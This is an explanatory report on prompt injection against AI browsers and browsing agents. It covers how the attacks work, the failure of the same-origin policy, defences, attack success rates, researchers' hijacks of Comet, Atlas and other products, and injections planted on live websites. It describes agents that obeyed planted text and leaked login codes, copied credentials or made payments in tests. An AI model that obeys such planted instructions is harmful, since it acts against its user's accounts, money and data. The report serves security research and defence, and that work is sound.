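# Defending web-browsing AI agents against prompt injection, and who is liable when the defences fail

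## How a web page can take over a browsing agent

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing, sending or buying. An AI browser is a web browser or browser extension with such an agent built in. Current examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. A user might ask the agent to compare laptops across several shops or to book a table. The agent works in the user's own browser, where the user is often already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank.

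In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text or images in material that a browsing agent will read, and the agent obeys them as if they were instructions from its user. A successful attack, or hijack, makes the agent act for the attacker. Anthropic warns that "every webpage an agent visits is a potential vector for attack". Engineers have built many defences, but none is complete, so courts, banks and card companies will also have to decide who pays when a hijack costs somebody money.

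### The agent's loop

At the centre of a browsing agent is a large language model, a program that takes in a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and predicts what comes next. A model alone can only produce output. Software around it, the harness, turns that output into clicks and keystrokes and feeds the results back. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, a proposal for securing such agents, describe a loop of observing and acting, which runs roughly like this:

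1. The user types a request, for example to find the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday. The harness places it in the model's context, the running record that the model reads before each step, along with the developer's standing instructions.
2. The harness captures the current web page and adds it to the same context. The capture may be plain text, a structured outline of the page's headings, links and buttons, or a screenshot.
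3. The model chooses the next action and writes it out as a short command, such as a click on a particular button or some text to type into a particular box.
4. The harness carries out the command in the browser, using whatever accounts the user has open. The train company's website receives the click just as it would receive one from the user's own hand.
5. The page changes, the harness captures the new page, and the loop returns to the model's choice of action. It stops when the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

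The design has changed little since OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced an early agent that worked from screenshots. OpenAI's current developer guide offers both page text and screenshots as ways for an agent to read a page. Claude for Chrome takes screenshots of the active tab, according to Anthropic, so anything visible there can reach the model.

Strangers' text can reach the agent when it captures the page in step 2. The user wrote the request and the developer wrote the standing instructions, but anyone may have written the page. Zverev and Kim's team list three routes for an attacker: running an entire website, posting as an ordinary user on a trusted site (in a product review, say), or supplying the contents of a frame that a trusted page embeds, such as an advertisement. An agent that stays on reputable sites therefore still reads text by unvetted people.

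### A summary that goes wrong

Suppose a user opens an article about growing tomatoes and asks for a summary. In the comments below the article, a stranger has asked any AI system reading the page to write a poem about ducks. A human reader would ignore this, but the harness captures the article and comments together and passes them to the model. If the model treats the comment as a request rather than as part of the page's content, the user gets a poem about ducks instead of a summary.

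This failure does no harm, and the user can see at once that something went wrong. But if the agent had access to an open mailbox and a saved payment card, a stranger's comment could make it forward a private message or place an order through the same failure. The agent might still summarise the tomato article well, which would give the user no reason to look further.

The model is open to this because it receives everything in one sequence of tokens. As *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains, developers divide the sequence with role tags, which separate the user's words from other text, including web pages fetched by tools. Each role is supposed to carry a certain amount of authority, and a web page should carry very little. But the model has to learn to respect the tags, and models sometimes misjudge which role a passage belongs to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey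 of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly says that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, using the same conversion for instructions and all other text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that share one representation in this way and have no enforced separation between control and data. This does not rule out perfect prevention in models built differently, and the paper does not estimate how often attacks on current models succeed.

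A model's internal state contains a usable signal of whether the user has authorised a command or it is only text to work on. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from that internal state. The hardest test reversed the formatting between training and evaluation, so that a classifier relying on quotation marks or layout would fail. The classifier still scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one given only surface features scored 0.508. However, nothing forces the model's behaviour to follow this signal.

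### The name, and the comparison with databases

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that when OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence containing an instruction, it would follow the instruction instead, even when the request included a warning that this might happen. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that this was a security hole because developers were already building products by pasting other people's text below their own instructions.

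At that stage the attacker was usually the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks by somebody else. Language models had begun to fetch web pages and emails, so an attacker could leave instructions where a model was likely to retrieve them, without touching the victim's computer. The team called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. One product they examined was a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that could read the page on screen, a fairly direct ancestor of today's AI browsers. They argued that if a model had access to tools, processing retrieved text could amount to running a stranger's code. Every attack on a browsing agent discussed from here on is indirect.

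Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A library website, for example, might have a box for an author's name, and carelessly written code might paste whatever the visitor types into a command. A malicious visitor can then type something that the database treats as a further command, such as one to reveal or delete its records.

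Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database engine treats that text as a value and never as a command, whatever it contains. Willison hoped for a model that would similarly accept instructions through one channel and data through another. A reader soon told him that OpenAI already had a model with separate inputs of that sort, and that injection worked on it anyway. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he considered the two-channel solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

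In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, rejected the comparison with SQL injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison misleads security staff into expecting a similar cure. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce a distinction that already exists. Inside a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer its user's instructions, or marking which text is data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

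David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program with high privileges that somebody with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce both the chance of an attack and the harm it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted SQL without dealing with the risk, and that it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

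He argues from how the models work, and he hedges his claim ("very possible", "a good chance"). Companies that sell the products have not disputed it much. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a security researcher, Ariel Fogel, was still calling it an unsolved architectural problem in June 2026.

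That argument applies to the model, but the harness around it is ordinary software that can enforce rules. SPIDES hides untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions by replacing it with placeholders, and asks the user to approve any action that would break its rules. Zverev and colleagues report that it stopped every attack in their tests and completed between 67% and 86% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. But it relies on website operators to label which parts of their pages come from outsiders, and the researchers had built and labelled the 28 test websites themselves. On the open web, labelling would be a very large job for operators, who may see little reason to do it.

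### Why the browser's own protection does not help

Browsers defend against hostile websites with the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. The policy stops one website from reading another's data. An origin is roughly one website, but strictly, two pages share an origin only if their addresses have the same scheme (http or https), host name and port number. If a person has a bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the policy prevents the malicious site's code from seeing the account balance.

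Under the same-origin policy, a page can usually embed material from another origin, but its code cannot read that material, as web.dev explains. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* describes a similar limit on network traffic, where one origin may generally send information to another but may not receive information from it. The policy has never restricted what users do themselves. If a user copies an account number from the bank's page and pastes it into a form on another site, the browser does not interfere, because it treats the action as intentional.

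A browsing agent acts with the user's access, so it can carry data between websites without breaking the same-origin policy. It can read a bank's page because the user is logged in, keep what it read in its context, and type it into a form on the next site. The browser has nothing to block, because no website's code has read another website's data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers and conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that in such cases the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Browser makers have spent decades hardening the policy, but work on resisting prompt injection has barely begun, so this leaves users with a weaker defence.

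Data can leak this way without any attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that embeds a frame from a different site. The user asks the agent to summarise everything on the page and write the summary into one of the page's text boxes. The agent includes the contents of the frame, which passes one site's data to the other without anyone asking for it. The researchers tested five AI browsers and found leaks both with and without an attack.

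Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels each piece of data with the site where the agent read it. The user must approve before the agent writes that data into a different site. This eliminated leaks on their own test set. Zverev and colleagues think SOPGuard restricts the wrong thing. Many legitimate tasks move data between sites (collecting laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app, for instance), and each would trigger a request for approval. Yet SOPGuard would let an agent post a user's private account details in a public comment on the same site. When Zverev and colleagues ran their own attacks against SOPGuard, between 53% and 73% succeeded. Those tests assumed an attacker who fully controls the model's output once it has read untrusted text, which is harsher than real conditions, and they included attacks within a single site, which SOPGuard isn't designed to stop. The objection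 still holds, because an agent can act against its user without moving data between sites.

### Four places to defend

A defender can intervene at four places: the model, the content coming in, the actions going out, and the damage still possible if everything else fails. Engineers use the term "safeguards" for the defences they put around the model, as distinct from its training.

Developers can train the model to follow its user and ignore instructions in web pages. This benefits every user and requires no extra clicks. However, training only makes attacks less likely to succeed, and an adaptive attacker, who changes the next attempt after seeing one fail, can keep looking for a version that works.

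The usual defence for incoming content is a detector, a model or program that flags likely prompt injection before the agent acts on it. The detector has to be strict enough to catch attacks without raising false alarms over harmless pages. OpenAI is pessimistic about relying on such filters in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). In its experience, the most effective attacks now look less like crude commands and more like a con artist's persuasion. Spotting one is then about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

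Checks on the agent's actions do not depend on recognising the attack. The harness can restrict which sites the agent may visit, have a second model review each step, or require a confirmation, meaning that the user must approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's developer guide recommends keeping users in control of purchases, destructive changes and sending data, which includes typing sensitive information into a form. Confirmations slow the agent down, and a user who has already approved many of them may not read the next one closely.

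Limiting the damage means assuming that some attacks will get through. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to that employee, so the firm caps the refunds. Equivalent limits for a browsing agent include a low spending limit and a separate browser profile with few logins. Willison's rule of thumb for the worst case is the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. A browsing agent in a logged-in browser has all three as soon as it starts. Removing one helps, but according to Poireault, Fogel warned that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two. Fogel also said that lists of pre-approved commands had sometimes helped attackers because the commands they needed were already on the list.

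### Reading an attack success rate

Researchers and companies usually report how well a defence works as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The rate means little unless they also state the number of attempts and what they counted as one attack.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one success is about 39%. In general, for a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten attempts give the attacker about a 5% chance, 139 give slightly better than even odds, and 1,000 give more than 99%. On the web, an attempt can take very little effort, because someone who plants text on a busy page gets a new attempt each time an agent reads it. At 0.5% each, 10,000 readings would produce about 50 hijacks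 on average, spread over many users.

Independence means that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. This is an assumption, and it can fail in the defender's favour. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack an agent into five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to sending a ransom demand. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual rate was lower probably because the tasks differed a great deal, with some hijacks working most of the time and others hardly ever. Repeating an attack that hardly ever works helps the attacker little.

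A measured attack success rate can also understate the risk, because real attackers learn. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the agent they tested. The strongest attack the team developed specifically for that agent's model succeeded 81% of the time, on tasks the team had not used while developing it. The model was an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long since superseded, and the agent worked in simulated offices and banks, so neither number describes a current AI browser. But the gap between them shows that a rate measured with last year's attacks can be very low simply because nobody has yet tried hard against this year's model.

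The choice of what to count can change the results just as much. An average over tasks gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was beaten at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were also particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. An attacker who finds a way past a well-defended agent may therefore be able to reuse it against several others.

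## Seven AI browsers tested by the University of Washington

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, studied what happens to the same-origin policy when a browser contains an agent. In late January and early February 2026, they tested seven AI browsers: Brave with its Leo assistant, ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They found that in four of the browsers, a successful prompt injection on one site could expose data from another. They carried out such a theft on Atlas, using their own test data.

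The researchers chose the best-known AI browsers and the agents that established browser makers had added to their products. They left out Apple's Safari, whose AI could only summarise pages. They ran the latest stable version of each browser on a Mac and paid for a subscription where the free account was too limited.

### How the tests worked

The researchers built a set of small websites on two domains, which a browser treats as separate origins. Each page carried a different fact about an invented person called Alice. One page said that she liked cats, and a frame inside it, loaded from the other domain, said that she liked horses. The researchers asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. They used other pages in the same way to test whether the agent could read a second tab, or the version of a page that only this user would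 see.

They also typed text into boxes and asked the agent to read it back, then asked the agent to fill in the boxes itself. Finally, they told it to follow any instructions on the page. This is a very mild test of prompt injection, because the user has asked the agent to follow those instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to write a persuasive attack, since other researchers had already published many.

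Agents do not always respond to the same request in the same way, so the researchers recorded a behaviour if they saw it even once. When an agent failed, they repeated the attempt at least three times in fresh chats. They could not always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had been trained not to, and training is a much weaker guarantee. In early trials, for example, Atlas's ordinary mode sometimes included the contents of frames in its summaries, but it never did so in the official tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that training explained the change, in which case the agent may still have been able to read the frames.

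### What each agent could reach

Atlas appears twice in the table because its Agent Mode, in which it clicks and types for the user, behaved very differently from its ordinary mode.

| AI browser | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's open tab | Types into pages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Researchers took test data across sites |
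| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through its memory of past chats | Only after the user allows a switch to Agent Mode | No theft shown in this mode |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With the user's permission | Yes | Theft possible if an injection succeeds; a simple one failed |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With the user's permission | Yes | Theft possible if an injection succeeds; a simple one failed |
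| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Theft possible if an injection succeeds; a simple one failed |
| Brave Leo | No | With the user's permission | No | Conditions for theft not found |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes, without asking | No | Conditions for theft not found |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | Conditions for theft not found |

Gemini's entry changed during the study. Google released a feature called Auto Browse in late January, which let the agent type into pages for the first time.

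All seven browsers gave the agent the same pages the logged-in user saw, although Atlas's Agent Mode needed a setting switched on first. Claude and Atlas's Agent Mode could also read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude could run its own code inside any page, because Anthropic built it as a browser extension with access to every site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this the most dangerous ability an agent might have. They tested Claude in the setting that lets it act without asking, which carries a high-risk warning, so some users will have a more cautious configuration than the one tested.

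### Why an injection on one page could expose another

Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could all read another site's data and send it elsewhere. The only remaining protection was the model's resistance to prompt injection.

An agent that summarises a webmail page reads both the emails and any advertisement another company has placed there, and text in the advertisement might get the agent to send the emails to the advertiser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed on Atlas that an embedded frame could steal data from the page around it, and that a page could steal data from a frame inside it. They worry more about malicious frames, because websites today seldom let untrusted sites embed pages that contain private information.

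Roesner and Kohlbrenner call their Atlas result a full proof of concept, but they also describe the injection in it as simplified, and OpenAI declined their report, saying they had no complete end-to-end attack. The experiment shows that data can pass from one site through the agent to another, but it is weaker evidence of how easily a page could take control of Atlas.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the research group Zenity Labs hijacked Atlas, Gemini, Claude, Comet and Copilot in Edge, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Zenity attacked later versions than the University of Washington did, so the two sets of results can't be combined to show a complete attack on one product. Still, Gemini, Claude and Comet had refused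 a simple injection in February, and those refusals evidently gave little protection against more determined attackers.

An injection can also make an agent act on another site, for instance by filling in and submitting a form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the conditions for this in the same four products. They demonstrated part of the attack on Claude, which followed instructions in a frame from one site and changed a page on another. This wasn't a hijack, because Claude asked for confirmation first and the researchers gave it.

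The agent's memory creates a further problem that needs no injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet all drew on past chats when the user switched tabs. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list seven animals that Alice liked, collected from several pages and conversations. If a user visits a fake bank website that gives a false telephone number, the agent might recognise the site as fake at the time and still offer the number months later when the user asks how to call the bank. The researchers did not carry out such an attack, but they did see Atlas mix up which page a remembered fact had come from. Roesner told the University of Washington that some agents mixed information from different sites, probably because they were revising and compressing their memories.

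### What protected Brave, Edge and Firefox

Firefox had the strictest design. Its agent received information about a page only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. Firefox then wrote a request containing the text of the main page, without any frames, and displayed it to the user in the chat. The agent could not open another tab or type anything. An attacker might still manipulate the summary, but could not use the agent to fetch data from elsewhere.

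Brave's Leo read other tabs only when the user added them to the request. It did not read what the user had typed into a page and could not type there itself. Copilot in Edge seemed not to detect frames, and told the researchers it could not control elements on a page. Agents don't describe their own abilities very reliably, but Copilot's answers were consistent. Edge was the only browser whose agent read tabs from different sites without asking, but Copilot's inability to act on pages removed the obvious way for an attacker to send stolen data out.

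These limits make the agents less useful. None of the three could fill in a form, so none could book a table or buy a train ticket. They also missed frames from the same website as the main page, although the same-origin policy would have allowed access to them. Many sites use frames for ordinary content, so a summary could leave out material the user can see. Firefox users could not ask for a comparison of two open tabs. The University of Washington noted that Firefox AI Mode was both the least risky browser in the study and the most limited.

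Makers are unlikely to accept those limits for long. Brave had announced in August 2025 that it was developing Leo into an agent that could book a flight on request. Some of the safety that the researchers found in Leo therefore existed only because Brave had not finished this feature. Edge may also have been among the safer browsers only temporarily, since Zenity hijacked Copilot just six months later.

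Roesner and Kohlbrenner think better engineering could recover some of the lost usefulness. They point out that browser makers faced this problem before, when browsers began to run each website in a separate process for security. Engineers had to rebuild even the find-in-page feature, because a page might contain frames from several sites. They suggest using a separate agent for each site, recording where every piece of information came from, and adding controls for sensitive actions that only a human can operate. They are less confident in asking users to approve each step, because earlier research found that people miss warnings and grow tired of them.

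### How the makers responded

The researchers gave every maker more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers describe as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the paper was written, but the University of Washington later listed it as having declined.

Neither account names a specific fix. The university's announcement in April 2026 said there was no clear way to solve the problems while keeping the browsers' abilities. Security researchers usually report a coding mistake, which the maker then corrects, but here the makers had deliberately given the agent access to frames and forms because users want an agent that can handle them. In June, Wang and colleagues were still reporting leaks between sites.

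Other researchers have had similar trouble getting makers to treat the design itself as a flaw. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits made much the same diagnosis in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* and recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. It did not name the products it had attacked because their makers had declined to coordinate on disclosure.

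Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the University of Washington's work, and the researchers found Edge to be among the safer browsers. But they also reported that Copilot had unrestricted access to tabs, and they have published their test pages so that others can repeat the experiments.

The paper recommends avoiding AI browsers for now, but in a Q&A for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend only caution. They warn particularly against Claude for Chrome because it can run code in web pages.

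### Comet: a fix that did not last

Perplexity had already tried to repair a reported hijack of Comet the previous summer. Chaikin and Sahib, two members of Brave's security staff, described the attack in *Agentic Browser Security*. It began with a comment on the discussion site Reddit. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code from their open mailbox and sent both to the attacker, without any further action by the user. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

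Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a fix within two days, but Brave tested again on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August, another test suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published its account a week later. After publication, further testing showed that Comet was still open to attacks of the same kind, and Brave reported the problem again.

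Chaikin and Sahib traced the flaw to Comet passing page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. A maker can block one version of an attack without fixing the cause, so the test on 13 August may have shown only that the known version no longer worked. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed another injection flaw in Comet and one in a smaller AI browser, Fellou.

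Brave competes with Perplexity and was building its own agent at the time, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's failure. But its disclosure gave specific details and dates, and Brave added a correction when further testing overturned its finding of 13 August. Brave's work seems to have had some influence on other makers. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas.

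### LayerX: six tools, one fix

In June 2026 the security company LayerX reported that it had hijacked all six tools it tested: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. The user had to open a malicious page and ask the agent to complete a task on it. Each agent then copied login credentials from a code repository where the user was logged in and gave them to the attacker. None of the six identified this as an action to refuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* noted that the credentials were in a harmless file LayerX had planted for the test.

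LayerX had sent most of its reports in October 2025 and its report to Anthropic in January 2026. By the time it published, only OpenAI had fixed the fault. Anthropic had tried, but LayerX found that its patch did not work. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never answered. This is LayerX's own account. Infosecurity Magazine asked the makers for comment but had no replies to include in its article.

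The headline figure of "all six" combines results from products that LayerX had reported up to eight months before publication, and at least one was no longer vulnerable in June. LayerX does not state how many attempts it needed for each product.

LayerX, which sells browser security, launched a product in February 2026 to protect companies that use AI browsers (TechIntelPro, *LayerX Launches Agentic Browser Protection Solution*, 2026). The business is now part of Akamai's range under the name Workforce Protector (Akamai, 2026). A frightening result helps to sell such a product, but OpenAI's decision to fix the fault is some evidence that the result was real.

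OpenAI declined the University of Washington's report about what Atlas allowed an agent to reach, but it fixed LayerX's working attack. A maker that waits for a working attack may fix many individual faults while leaving the agent with the same access, which the next successful injection can use.

### A malicious extension as another way in

An attacker can also control an agent through a malicious browser extension instead of a web page. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported on BragJack, an attack of this kind developed by the firm Forever Security. The extension could control the agents in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome. It could not control Chrome's own agent, but in Chrome it could read the user's files and switch on the camera and microphone. Scanning web pages for prompt injection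 does not address this attack, because the commands come from the extension. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. Forever Security had seen no real attacks of this kind. Udinmwen's *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (2026) had reported a similar weakness in Claude for Chrome two months before the Hacker News report, after researchers had alerted Anthropic several times.

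### How often it happens

A single successful attack disproves a claim that a browser's design prevents cross-site theft. It also shows what an attacker could reach, such as a mailbox or a code repository, which helps a company decide what to keep away from an agent. But it gives almost no information about how often the attack succeeds. Roesner and Kohlbrenner marked a behaviour as present after one occurrence, so a tick in their tables could mean that an agent did it every time or only once in several attempts.

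Their negative results are similarly hard to turn into a rate. If an agent obeyed a particular injection one time in five, it would still have about a 51% chance of resisting three independent attempts (0.8³). If it obeyed one time in 200, the chance would be over 98%. Three failed attempts therefore cannot rule out a success rate that would matter on a busy page. The researchers did not need to measure this rate because they were studying what happens after an injection succeeds.

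Security researchers also choose which attacks to develop, and they seldom publish the ones that fail. The six successes out of six in LayerX's report therefore don't mean that malicious pages hijack these products 100% of the time. For ordinary users, the risk depends on how often their agents encounter hostile text, how often the agents follow it, and which accounts are open at the time. Researchers who send an agent to hostile pages they wrote themselves ensure that it encounters hostile text, so their tests don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

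## Prompt injections found on the live web

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described eleven public websites containing text planted for AI agents to obey. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* links ten of them to one operator, who was trying to make agents pay. One site posed as documentation for programming software and presented buying a $3 licence as a routine setup step. An agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the operator's wallet. In return it got a fake licence key. The operator had also raised the site's search ranking so that agents looking for the software would find it.

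Zscaler does not explain how it found this site. It found the others through the operator's GitHub account, which held ten code projects, each linked to a similar website. Judging by their names, several were meant to attract people who wanted to automate restaurant bookings, visa applications or purchases of limited-edition trainers.

The eleventh site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its planted text tried to make AI systems recommend the site as the real DeBank, presumably so that people would visit it. The text did not ask agents for money.

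Zscaler did not identify a victim of either campaign. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the site offered human visitors the same fake licence at the same price.

Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money, and sent it to the software site using 26 different models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. The fake DeBank fooled two other models, but only when they did not have the real site to compare it with. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", although the tests took place in a sandbox. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) makes clear that the results came from the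 company's own tests.

Other accounts were less careful. SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, suggests that agents in ordinary use had made payments. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, goes further and attributes financial losses to the campaigns.

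Accounts like these treat four separate events as one: someone plants instructions on a page, an agent reads them, the agent obeys them, and a person loses something. Public evidence of planted instructions is plentiful, but there is much less evidence of agents reading and obeying them in real use, and none of the reports discussed here documents a loss.

### How much planted text there is

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most thorough public count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and two reviewers then removed matches from tutorials, news articles and other harmless pages. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

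Results from two search services that scan for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers sorted these by apparent aim, and a single injection could have more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of total | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
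| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Change the output, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but much of it targets scrapers, the programs that copy websites in bulk. Many of the people behind it probably just want to keep scrapers away. Only 157 of the disruptive injections contained damaging computer commands. These and the 13 attempts to steal data make up about 1.1% of the total. No category covers payments, though some attempts to trigger payments may be among the injections with no clear purpose.

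Website operators planted 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data on their own sites, while ordinary users planted fewer than 2%, in places such as comments and forum posts. Injections like the Reddit comment that Brave used against Comet therefore seem rare so far. However, Common Crawl misses much of social media, where strangers' comments are most common. The search also missed images, unfamiliar wording and pages that a site shows only to AI agents, so the researchers describe their count as a lower bound.

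Google searched Common Crawl too, using monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates its report to 23 April 2026. Google began with a phrase search, had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on the page, and finished with a human review. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because the page was about prompt injection. (Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its own article on the subject with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it.)

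The remaining injections were mostly pranks, advice to AI systems on summarising the page, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI systems stay away. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete files. Most of the writers seemed to be individuals experimenting or joking. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of pages or their share of the total, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

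Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, gives a more alarming picture. It draws on detections by Palo Alto Networks' own systems and describes twelve cases in detail. Four of these were attempts to get money. One injection was meant to make agents buy a pair of running shoes for $45, and another to make them pay $5,000. Of all Unit 42's detections, 28.6% were intended to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content moderation.

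The last two aims make up nearly a quarter of Unit 42's detections, compared with 1.1% for theft and damaging commands in the Khodayari survey. The categories do not match exactly, and a security company's detections are not a random sample of the web. Unit 42 also grades an injection by the harm it would do if it worked, so it rates a command to delete files as critical. Google found similar commands but thought they were unlikely to succeed. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither company estimates how common injections are on the web as a whole.

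Check Point, another security company, reported that detections of longer malicious text rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These prompts are inputs to AI systems, so the figure doesn't directly measure the share of web pages with planted text. Because longer text is more typical of indirect injection, Check Point inferred that indirect injection was rising. In *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, it turned this inference into a headline stating that indirect prompt injections had risen fivefold. Detections can also rise because a company has improved its detector or gained different customers.

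Security companies' findings overlap as well. The running-shoe site in Unit 42's March report is also in Zscaler's July list, as one of the ten sites linked to the GitHub account, so adding the two lists together would count it twice. Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point, like LayerX, sell protection against the attacks they report.

### Whether agents read it and obey

Planted text can stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages and found that 66% of those available from a year earlier already contained an injection. AI systems have very probably read many of these pages, but the surveys did not observe any browsing agent doing so. The operators of 18 websites may have records of AI systems obeying injections, because they planted text that asks an AI system to reveal itself, for example by contacting a particular server.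 The survey does not include those records.

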